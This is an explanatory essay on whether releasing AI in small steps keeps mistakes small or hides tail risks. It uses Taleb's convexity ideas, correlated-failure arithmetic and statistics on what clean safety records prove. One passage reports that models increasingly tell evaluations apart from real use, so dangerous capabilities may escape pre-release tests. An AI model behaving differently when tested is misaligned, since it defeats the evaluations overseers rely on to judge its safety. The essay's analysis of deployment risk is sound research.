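# Does releasing AI in small increments keep mistakes small or hide tail risks?

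## Small releases and two kinds of exposure to error

Incremental release means putting a technology into use in limited steps instead of all at once. Drug companies, aircraft makers and software firms all practise some version of it. In AI, it has also become a safety argument. OpenAI argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* for deploying successively more powerful systems, so that people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Critics reply that a run of small failures does not protect against a large one, and that people may come to depend on the same few AI systems in the meantime. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "small".

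### Four ways for a release to be small

A release can be small because the new system does only a little more than the last one. OpenAI's early 2025 policy post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the steady growth of AI's usefulness as an advantage for safety, because the world encounters "incrementally better capabilities."

A release can also be small because few people get it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, recommends starting with a small, selected group of customers who reach the model through the developer's own servers. If something goes wrong, the developer can then update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer",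 according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that about 20 vetted partners had the model until the Commerce Department cleared it for wide release less than two weeks later. The release was very small in number of users but not in capability, since GPT-5.6 was the company's newest and strongest model.

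Permissions separately limit what an AI system can do. A system may be able to read a file but not change it, or draft a payment but not send it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that, other things being equal, tighter permissions reduce the likelihood, severity and duration of harm. It opposes deployment in a few settings, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

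Finally, a trial can be short, which leaves less time for damage but also less time to learn. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Two weeks without visible problems is therefore decent evidence against faults that appear on the first day, but almost no evidence against faults that develop slowly.

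A company can honestly call a release small when it is small in one sense and large in another. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads invoices for small businesses, and one night it ships an update that reads handwriting slightly better. The gain in capability is tiny, but the update goes to all 40,000 customers at once. If the new version misreads one bank's account numbers, it will misread them in 40,000 offices by morning. Now suppose the company instead picks ten customers for a two-week trial and, for the first time, lets the assistant send payments without anyone's approval. That release is short and reaches few users, but it is a very large step for the ten businesses, because errors in a single night could empty their accounts.

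A small release can also become a large one without the company deciding to expand it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service and withheld the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machine. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. After that, the company could not recall them.

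### Staged release and iterative deployment

Two policies often go under the name of gradual release. In staged release, a developer gives one model to progressively larger groups of users. Iterative deployment is a policy about a whole series of models: the developer releases each one so that its use informs the safety work on the next. (The older literature is confusing on this point. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) uses "staged release" for OpenAI's publication of its model GPT-2 in four sizes, the smallest first.)

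A company can practise iterative deployment without staged deployment, and vice versa. It could release every new model to the entire public on the first day and still be deploying iteratively, provided it studied what happened before building the next. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment when it set out its approach in 2025.

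Staged release gives every user the same model, so a fault that the first ten users found and the developer fixed stays fixed for later users, though a larger crowd will also try things the first ten never thought of. Under iterative deployment the model changes, so lessons from one release help only if they also apply to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the policy works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so alike. OpenAI partly agrees, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

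### Cheap errors and rare disasters

The harm a step can do when it goes wrong matters as much as the size of the step. In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability, gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus and tastes it. If the dish is better, the cook keeps the change. If it is worse, the cook throws out a spoonful and has lost almost nothing. Wilder experiments do no harm here, since they raise the chance of a splendid dish without increasing the loss from a bad one. This is convex exposure, in which losses from surprises are limited and gains are not, so variation helps on average. Taleb puts the search for the first antimicrobial drugs in the same class, because researchers in the 1920s tried hundreds of dyes with little idea of why any should work, and a single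 success made up for all the failures. He does not think trial and error is good in itself, since errors also crash planes. It helps when each error does little harm and the experimenter is free to discard the result.

Someone who sells flood insurance in a single town collects premiums every month, and in most years nobody claims. If the river rises a little over its wall, it ruins a few cellars, but if it rises twice as far over, it ruins most of the town and the insurer too. This is concave exposure, meaning that losses grow faster than the size of the surprise, so variation hurts on average. Taleb thinks banks were in much the same position before the financial crisis. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (2010), he blames pay schemes that rewarded bets with a high chance of a small profit and a small chance of a large loss. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), he estimated that banks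 had lost over $1 trillion by betting against rare events, more than banking had earned in its whole history. He describes research as "a form of reverse-banking" because he sees its exposure as the opposite of theirs.

The flood is a tail risk, a risk from rare but very large events. When a few such events account for much of the total, the distribution is heavy-tailed. Taleb gives an extreme example of a derivatives portfolio that depended on British interest rates. Close to 99 per cent of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came on one day, when the European Monetary System collapsed.

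Correlated failure happens when many systems or users fail together because they share a cause. An insurer can spread a tail risk over many towns, but not if the towns share a river and one storm would flood them all. Similarly, all 40,000 customers of the invoice assistant would get the same bad update. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the failure of one widely adopted model from several different models failing together. Buying from a second supplier protects a business against the failure of one model, but may not help if the suppliers' models share a flaw.

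Latent risk is potential harm that builds up without producing visible failures. Suppose the invoice assistant works well for three years. Its customers stop checking payments by hand, and later they lay off the bookkeepers who knew how to check them. Nothing has gone wrong, but a bad update would now do far more damage than in the first year.

### Why a calm record looks the same from both positions

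Taleb tells of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each feeding adds to the turkey's statistical evidence that people care about its welfare, so that evidence is strongest on day 1,000, the day before the farmer kills the bird. Taleb also mentions a friend who bought a package of subprime loans on the grounds that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe.

Two AI developers could have identical logs showing three years of minor complaints and quick fixes, even if one company's product can't do serious harm and the other's can but hasn't yet. Taleb explains why more careful statistics would not help much: many different distributions can produce the same run of observations, and they differ precisely on the events outside that run. In the *Glossary* to his book *The Black Swan*, he calls treating an absence of evidence for rare disasters as evidence that they are absent the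 "round-trip fallacy".

Many products with calm records really are safe, so a calm record is not a sign of danger. Finding out which ones are safe means looking beyond the log to how much harm the worst failure would do, who could stop it, and how many others would fail at the same time. The answers are written down in an insurance contract but usually not for an AI product, so people who agree on every entry in the log can still disagree about which of the two kinds of exposure they have.

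A release can also expose different parties to error in different ways. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, consider someone who shares in the gains from a risk, bears none of the losses and is judged only on past performance. That person has an incentive to push risks into rare, large events that do not show up in past performance. An AI developer is less sheltered, since it can face lawsuits and lose customers. But a release can still be convex for the company, which can drop a product that fails, and concave for the customers who have rebuilt their work around it.

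### The two claims

Defenders of incremental release argue that developers learn things from real use that they could not learn by thinking beforehand. OpenAI argues that lessons from the current system make the next one safe. Each release exposes faults and misuse while the system is still weak enough to do only modest damage, developers correct what they find, and laws and habits have time to adjust. The alternative, on this view, is to release nothing for a long time and then release one very powerful system that has to work the first time. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, extends the position to society as a whole, which has "to contend with each successive level of AI capability", and adds that OpenAI does not intend this to be its only safety strategy.

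Critics argue that the danger can grow even while failures stay small. Each release may be harmless on its own, but people and institutions come to depend on it, and often on the same few suppliers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect at one of them would affect thousands of policyholders at once. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that harm can also build slowly, as outputs that are each acceptable narrow someone's views or weaken their judgement over months of repetition and feedback. On this view, fixing small failures increases trust and use, which makes the rare large failure worse.

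### What could count as evidence

Some of the relevant evidence is theoretical. Mathematics can show when many small steps do less harm than one large step, given how fast harm grows and conditions such as failures being survivable and independent of one another, but not that any actual product meets those conditions. Economists can model how quickly a society that learns by deploying should deploy, though the answer depends on the damages and rates of learning they assume. Arguments about very advanced AI concern systems that nobody has released. They can identify a kind of failure after which no one could make a correction, but evidence from past releases can only make their premises more or less believable.

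The histories of aviation, medicine, software and self-driving cars provide more concrete evidence. We can learn from them whether gradual release caught dangerous faults, and what investigators, regulators and recall powers had to be in place for it to do so. Applying these lessons to AI relies on an analogy that may fail. The record of chatbots and AI agents is direct evidence, but it is short, and all of Taleb's objections to short, calm records apply to it.

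Incident counts cover only the failures that people noticed and reported. They can show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes that reports of it are rising, but they don't measure latent risk, which has not yet produced an incident. Insurers' loss data may also be a poor guide to that risk. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in existing policies, and insurers neither priced nor tracked it. They also expect loss statistics to lag behind the technology, because the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months.

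Tests before release may fail to show that a step is larger than it looks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after deployment. This makes experience from real use more valuable, but it also means that a developer may release a much larger step than it intended.

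Measurements of shared errors and of reliance are the most relevant to the critics' concern. Researchers can test whether different models give the same wrong answers, or whether people do worse at a task once the AI is gone. Such results can show that the conditions for a correlated failure exist, but not that one will occur or how bad it would be. Li and colleagues add that checks on single outputs and studies of use over time answer different questions, so finding no problem with one method does not rule out problems the other could detect. Cause is also hard to establish in long studies. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already alone. Distinguishing these possibilities requires repeated observation and a suitable comparison group.

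## When many small steps do less harm than one large one

In a story from the rabbinical literature, a king swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. He soon regrets it but can't break his oath, so an adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and pelting the boy with those. Taleb (2012) retells the story in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*. The pebbles together weigh as much as the stone, so the advice works only because harm rises faster than weight. Taleb's test for this accelerating harm is whether doubling the dose more than doubles the harm. If it does, dividing the dose helps.

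### Jensen's inequality

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the inequality behind the story in 1906. Write h(x) for the harm from a shock of size x. If each extra unit of shock does more harm than the one before, then

E[h(X)] ≥ h(E[X])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. In words, the average harm is at least as large as the harm from an average shock. If each extra unit does less harm than the one before, the inequality reverses, and if every unit does the same harm, the two sides are equal.

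*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives the example of a government that expects unemployment of 9 per cent and therefore forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 per cent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. If 8 and 10 per cent are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion. The government is right about average unemployment but underestimates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion because it ignores the variation around that average.

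The same inequality makes variation an advantage for a convex exposure. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, applies the inequality to a portfolio of companies with limited liability. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so bigger swings in how the companies do raise the portfolio's expected value. Creditors bear the losses beyond that point, so the same swings hurt them.

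### How Taleb and Douady define fragility

Economists have usually described risk in terms of people's aversion to it. Taleb and Douady wanted a definition of fragility that would also work for a coffee cup, which has no preferences. In their definition, something is fragile if slightly more variability greatly increases serious damage, meaning outcomes below a chosen threshold K. They measure variability on the bad side by the expected shortfall from all outcomes worse than some central value. Fragility is how fast the part of that shortfall from outcomes below K grows when the whole shortfall grows a little.

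One object can be more fragile than another at a mild threshold K and less fragile at a severe one. In this paper, antifragility, Taleb's word for gaining from disorder, requires both gains that grow with variability and no fragility on the loss side. Large possible gains therefore can't make up for an open-ended loss.

Nobody can observe the full distribution of outcomes for most objects. Taleb and Douady avoid this problem with a theorem that links fragility to the shape of an object's response to stress. Roughly, if damage accelerates as stress approaches the threshold, the object is more fragile than the source of the stress. An engineer can therefore assess a bridge's fragility from how it responds to load, without knowing how often each load will occur.

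They also argue that anything fragile that has lasted a while must suffer accelerating harm as shocks get larger. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If each did its proportional share of a big earthquake's damage, they would already have brought down every house. This argument is good for cups and houses, which have been through millions of small shocks, but weaker for a product that has been on sale for six months. Even for houses, it doesn't establish the size of shock at which serious damage begins.

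### Testing whether harm accelerates

Suppose a bank reports what it would lose if the stock market fell by 15 per cent. Taleb and Douady would ask it to repeat the calculation for falls of 10 and 20 per cent. If the loss grows more between 15 and 20 per cent than between 10 and 15, losses are accelerating, and the bank is in more danger than the single figure suggests. They mention Dexia, a bank that got into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test.

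Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, turned this test into a single number:

H = [f(a + d) + f(a − d)] / 2 − f(a)

Here f(a) is the bank's capital after a shock of size a, and d is a small change in the shock. A negative H means that the bank loses more from a slightly worse shock than it gains from a slightly milder one. The test was tried on 12 large US banks in a simulated recession. The first bank ended with a capital ratio of 1.639 per cent. With slightly worse growth the ratio was 0.373, and with slightly better growth it was 2.835. The average is 1.604, so H is −0.035, which means that losses accelerate mildly as the shock worsens.

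One bank ranked seventh for capital lost in the ordinary stress test but first for acceleration when growth varied. Another ranked second for capital lost and eighth for acceleration. A regulator who tested only one level of shock would have worried about the second bank and overlooked the first.

Taleb and colleagues compare the method to measuring a child with a faulty tape measure. The height will be wrong, but repeated measurements will still show whether the child is growing. A model that gets the size of a loss wrong may likewise show whether losses accelerate. They set conditions, including that the model's error should not change direction from one shock to the next.

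### Splitting a shock

If harm equals the square of a shock's size, one shock of size 10 does 100 units of harm. Ten shocks of size 1 do 1 unit each, or 10 in total, so splitting the shock removes nine tenths of the harm.

By Jensen's inequality, when harm accelerates with the size of a shock, the average shock does less harm than the shocks do on average. For example, if harm is the square of the shock, one shock of 10 and nine of 0 do an average harm of 10, while their average, a shock of 1, does a harm of 1. Ten shocks of 1 therefore do a total harm of 10, compared with 100 for a single shock of 10. The same reasoning applies to any harm that starts at zero and accelerates, and to any number of pieces.

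If harm is the square root of the shock, one shock of 10 does about 3.2 units of harm and ten shocks of 1 do 10, so splitting makes things worse. This happens when most of the harm comes from making any change at all, however small. If every update to office software requires a morning of staff retraining, ten small updates take ten mornings. A country switching from driving on the left to driving on the right would be unwise to switch only the lorries first, because they would meet oncoming traffic in the same lane.

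Taleb's favourite real example is the French bank Société Générale. In January 2008 it discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up a huge hidden position, and it sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days, which itself pushed prices down. Taleb and colleagues reason that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total. That is plausible, though nobody could test it, and the bank did not think it could wait.

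Some projects are hard to divide into small steps. Taleb cites research on cost overruns by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. Overruns grow markedly with size for bridges and tunnels, which builders must plan as a whole. Roads show no serious size effect, because crews build them in short segments and correct small errors as they go. The risk of overruns therefore depends on the size of the largest piece that has to work all at once.

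The calculation that gave 10 instead of 100 also assumes that the ten small shocks arrive separately and that conditions recover fully after each one. AI releases can break both assumptions.

### Failing together

Suppose a thousand businesses use an AI system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a failure this month. The expected number of failures is 10, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared cause, such as a bad update that has a 1 per cent chance of going out and would make all thousand fail.

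Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of a failure that stops them paying their suppliers. The failures may be independent, or a shared cause may make all 1,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is ten either way, so if harm is proportional to that number, the two cases are equally bad on average. But harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Ten businesses can ring the bank and sort out the problem, while a thousand will jam the phone lines. If harm is the square of the number failing together, the expected harm is about 110 for independent failures and 10,000 (1 per cent of a million) for the shared cause.

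Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If n users each fail with probability p, and every pair of users has the same correlation ρ, then the number of failures N has variance

Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The expected square is this variance plus the square of the expected number, which here is 100. Because of the (n − 1) in the formula, even a weak correlation matters in a large group.

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Variance | Expected square |
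|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 109 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 999 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a small trial, nearly doubles the expected harm, and a correlation of 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

The more dangerous system, in which failures share a cause, will usually have fewer failures in its log, because 99 months out of 100 pass without any. When failures are independent, the chance of a month without one is about 1 in 23,000, so the developer hears complaints all the time.

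Taleb imagines replacing Société Générale with ten smaller banks, each with a rogue trader like Jérôme Kerviel but on a smaller scale. He concludes that their combined losses would be close to nothing, provided the traders act independently and at random times. If all ten banks had to sell on the same morning, the sales would again total $70 billion.

An estimate of ρ from ordinary conditions may not hold in a crisis. In *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to his book *Antifragile*, Taleb recalls that when he was a trader, a correlation could be 0.8 over one long period and −0.2 over another, and that the changes were even more abrupt in times of stress.

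### Adding to a growing stock

In the third example, no failure occurs until the end. Suppose the loss from a failure of a shared AI system equals the square of its percentage share of users. The developer makes fifty releases, and each adds one percentage point. A failure after the first release would cause a loss of 1, while a failure after the fiftieth would cause a loss of 2,500. The first release adds 1 to the possible loss, the second adds 3, and the last adds 99, although each adds the same share of users.

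If the developer had gone straight to a 50 per cent share, the loss from a failure would also have been 2,500, so splitting the growth into fifty releases did not reduce the final exposure. A small step limits how much one release adds to the exposure, but it does not reduce what earlier releases have built up.

Traffic works the same way. Taleb writes that at five in the morning, New York's roads can take many more cars with almost no effect on his trip to the airport. Later in the day, by his rough figures, 10 per cent more cars can make the trip 50 per cent longer. The same extra car therefore delays people much more at the busy hour than at five.

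The square is an assumption. If the loss were proportional to the share, every release would add the same amount and the total would be 50. One reason to expect the loss to grow faster than the share is that users of a failed system need somewhere else to go. Rivals can take in the users of a system with 1 per cent of the market, but they probably can't absorb half the market overnight. Taleb calls it a squeeze when people have to act immediately, whatever it costs. His example is a traveller who bought a $400 ticket to Frankfurt, finds the connecting flights cancelled, and has to pay $4,000 for a direct flight.

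A defender of incremental release could answer that each release also makes the system more reliable. That helps, but the chance of failure would have to fall by a factor of 2,500 to keep the expected loss where it was after the first release. If it fell only tenfold, the expected loss would still be 250 times that level.

Releasing in fifty steps gives the developer fifty chances to stop. To use them well, someone has to track the total exposure, because reviewers who look only at what is new in each release will find every change equally harmless.

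### Five conditions

The three examples suggest that small releases keep mistakes small only if the failures are survivable, noticed in time, reversible, independent of one another, and acted on.

Splitting a shock of 10 into ten shocks of 1 does not help something that breaks at 1. Taleb and Douady state their inequality only for shocks below the breaking point. Making a fatal failure rare at each step is also not enough if there are many steps, because a 1 per cent chance of ruin at each of fifty steps gives an overall chance of about 39 per cent.

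Small faults can pile up when updates ship faster than the faults are noticed. Suppose a developer ships an update every month, each update carries a hidden fault of size 1, and faults take four months to show. By then there are four of them. If harm grows with the square of a fault's size, the four do 16 units of harm if they combine, compared with 4 if they stay separate.

Noticing a fault is of little use if nobody can undo it. If the damage from ten shocks of 1 accumulates, the total reaches 10 and the harm reaches 100, the same as from one shock of 10. Taleb therefore recommends plans with frequent chances to exit, and says that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option. For AI, withdrawing the software may not be enough, because customers who let their bookkeepers go after adopting an invoice assistant can't rehire them as quickly as the company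 can switch the assistant off.

As the thousand businesses illustrate, many small steps do less harm than one large one when their failures are independent. Shared faults break this condition, but those that show up immediately are easy to catch, since a trial with ten users will reveal them as surely as a trial with ten thousand. The dangerous ones appear only after a trigger, such as a certain date or an attack, when everyone already has the product.

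Finally, somebody has to fix what went wrong. *Crisis without Collapse* shows that if every near miss of a given kind cuts the danger from the next one by a fixed proportion, the total danger from that kind stays below a ceiling, however many near misses there are. If the first near miss carries a 1 per cent chance of collapse and each one halves the chance for the next, the total can never exceed 2 per cent. If nobody fixes anything, the chance stays at 1 per cent each time, and a hundred near misses bring the total to 63 per cent. The result covers only kinds of failure that people already know about.

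A fix also has to work. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), which is about cyberattacks on infrastructure, proposes testing this by exposing the system to the same limited disturbance before and after the change and checking that it does better the second time. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should deliberately seek out recoverable failures in simulations and small trials and use them to strengthen systems, but they warn that new vulnerabilities can appear faster than any cycle of patches.

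Doing well on four of these conditions does not make up for failing the fifth. A team that finds and fixes every fault within an hour may still act too late if one of those faults can ruin all its customers in ten minutes.

### Objections to Taleb's framework

The usual objection is that nobody knows the harm curve. Falkenblog's *taleb mishandles fragility* (2012), a scathing review of *Antifragile* on a finance blog, points out that the formula for fragility needs a threshold K and a probability distribution for an uncertain parameter. The review argues that both are subjective, and that if the probability of extreme events can't be estimated, nobody can show that a given choice was wrong.

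In *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature* about a different review, Taleb says that we don't need an item's history or statistics, and only need to find out whether harm accelerates. This is a fair reply where we have a usable model, such as a bank's balance sheet. Even then, Taleb and Douady concede that their test can't detect a variable missing from the model. The test can also miss harm that rises gently through the whole range tested and then jumps. Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the test with larger shocks, but add that the tester should never claim to know the whole curve.

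AI products often have no model to recalculate, so someone has to run experiments. *Preparing for Black Swans* (2024) argues that observing a system's single history can't establish antifragility, and that researchers need to expose the system to several levels of stress or simulate them. The maker of the invoice assistant could easily do some of this. It could switch the assistant off for one hour, then two, then four, at a few offices that agree to it, and see whether the backlog more than doubles each time. It could not safely switch off all 40,000 customers at once to find out how they fail together. *Beyond Resilience* describes a related difficulty with infrastructure, where there is often only one physical system, so comparing the old and new versions under various disturbances may not be feasible. The harm curve is therefore hardest to measure for large, simultaneous failures, the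 part that matters most to critics of incremental release.

Others object that people can apply the label after the fact. Shermer (2012), in *Creative Resilience*, the review that prompted Taleb's letter, warns of hindsight bias and confirmation bias. Taleb argues that size makes animals and companies fragile, but Shermer says that mammoths and failed corporations are easy examples to find, and that many large mammals are doing fine, as are Apple and Google. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* asks whether the supposedly antifragile financial options, evolution and exercise have anything in common. It also disputes Taleb's claim that Spartan soldiers are antifragile and bloggers fragile. The reviewer says that a flood would drown soldiers in heavy armour, and that the reviewer's own blog gained readers in every recent crisis.

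Taleb replied to Shermer that the link between fragility and accelerating harm is mathematical and does not rest on examples. That is true of the theorem, but he would need measurements to show that mammoths, large companies or bloggers have the harm curve he assigns to them, and he has none for most of his examples.

Researchers have since stretched the word further. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a tool for analysing resilience, uses "antifragility" for resilience that improves from one disruption to the next, which is a claim about learning, not the shape of a harm curve. In *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez tested five systems built from language models on questions about bank risk, which they made harder by adding contradictions, ambiguity, irrelevant detail and outdated figures. Answer quality fell by 32 to 35 per cent, yet they classed all five systems as "antifragility-compatible".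 They acknowledge the drop and explain that the label means only that the systems' responses to stress contain patterns a later system might learn from, but the label alone could mislead buyers about how well the systems perform under stress.

Analysts can avoid this by naming the shock, the range and the person who bears the loss before they look at the results. For example, nobody can check the claim "This hospital is fragile" until it is restated as something like "This hospital's backlog more than doubles when an outage lasts twice as long." *Beyond Resilience* adds that a system can be antifragile to one kind of disturbance and fragile to another, so a general label would mislead even if it were based on careful measurement.

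Falkenblog notes that investors who buy protection against large market swings have usually lost money, because the protection costs more than it pays out. Astral Codex Ten similarly thinks that much of *Antifragile* depends on the assumption that convexity is too cheap, which Taleb doesn't really defend. Taleb replies that in research, no seller charges a premium for the chance of a discovery. That reply is less convincing for AI releases, because releasing a system in fifty steps instead of five means more reviews and a longer wait for whatever good it does, even if the large failure never comes.

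## What small failures can reveal about rare large ones

Releasing in many small steps takes time and requires reviews, but one benefit is the information it gives the developer. If ten customers use a product for two weeks without trouble, offering it to a hundred seems safer. How much safer depends on how rare the feared failure is and whether it has anything in common with the failures that turn up in a trial.

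### What a clean record proves

Suppose the invoice assistant makes n payments during a trial and none goes to the wrong account. If each payment independently has a chance p of going wrong, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

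Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

A trial of 3,000 payments with no errors therefore rules out error rates much above 1 in 1,000. But if 40,000 customers each make ten payments a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would misdirect 400 payments a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trial can't show that.

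In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Any death would lengthen the test. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. The safer the cars are, the longer this measurement takes, because there are fewer deaths to count.

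Aviation sets a much harder target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that software meets such a target. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they calculate that software which has run for T hours without failing will run for a further t hours with probability

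T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of lasting as long again. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. Confidence from other sources can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that confidence. Someone who wants even odds of surviving a million hours after testing for a thousand must hold roughly that belief before the test begins.

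Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

Most trials turn up failures, and developers fix them, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini found that, in tests of one command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so developers remove them first and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly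 5,000 years of running. A drop in recorded failures therefore shows that the frequent faults have gone, but the rare ones that remain could still be disastrous.

### Records that miss the worst events

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. For a heavy-tailed example, suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The worst fraction q of events causes a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the harm. With α = 1.16, the worst 20 per cent of events cause about 80 per cent of the harm, and the worst 1 per cent cause about 53 per cent.

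A record of 50 events has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of containing none of the worst 1 per cent of losses. If the smallest loss is $1,000, the true average loss is $7,250. The worst 1 per cent start at about $53,000 and average about $384,000. Records without any of these losses average around $3,400, less than half the true figure. A company that kept perfect accounts of its first 50 losses would therefore probably underestimate the average badly. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 events for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the worst 1 per cent.

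A developer could not reliably predict its large losses from 50 small ones, even if it knew that losses followed a Pareto distribution. Its estimate of the tail exponent α could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. At α = 1.48, the worst 1 per cent of events cause only 22 per cent of the harm, but at α = 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. The same 50 losses could therefore come from a business whose risks are manageable or ruinous.

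### Extending a safe record step by step

A developer deciding whether to expand next month needs to know that a product will be safe for the next stage rather than for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about aircraft. Airbus A320s had flown more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might amount to only about a thousand. Regulators can't get evidence for an aircraft type's whole future, but they can ask for enough to cover the first six months of a small fleet. If those months go well, they provide evidence to support flying a larger fleet for the next six.

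Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such an expansion can go. They start with a prior probability P, judged before any use, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. They make no assumption about how bad it is otherwise. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have got through its past use without a mishap. After a clean record, the chance of no mishap in k times as much further use is

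[P + (1 − P)u^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)u]

To be safe, they use the value of u that makes this probability lowest. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, that value is about 0.69 and the probability is 94 per cent. A fault would then have had only a 31 per cent chance of appearing so far, but would have an 84 per cent chance of appearing in the next stretch.

The prior probability needed depends on how far the developer wants to extend the record:

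| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Prior for 90% confidence | Prior for 95% confidence | Prior for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose the makers of the invoice assistant have a prior of 90 per cent and complete a clean two-week trial with ten customers. Those 20 customer-weeks of use support another 100. If they then release to all 40,000 customers, they will use up the 100 customer-weeks in about 25 minutes. If they instead release to 50 customers, then 300, 1,800 and 10,800, for two weeks each, each stage adds at most five times all previous use, and they can reach everyone ten weeks after the trial began. Staging makes a fault likely to appear while few customers are exposed, though it doesn't make a fault less likely to exist.

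A clean record covers less time when use is growing. If a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate, a clean year covers about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size. Software can spread faster than that. If its use doubles every three months, it accumulates another five times its total past use in just under eight months, however long the clean record is.

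The weak point is the prior belief that the system has a substantial chance of having no faults. Bishop and colleagues don't think this is generally plausible for complex systems based on machine learning, though it could be for a simple safety monitor in a closed site such as a mine. For more complex systems, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is below some tiny bound, but the simple calculation then works only while total use is small. In their example, a developer is 80 per cent confident that test cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the simple calculation is a good approximation for about the first 100 car-months.

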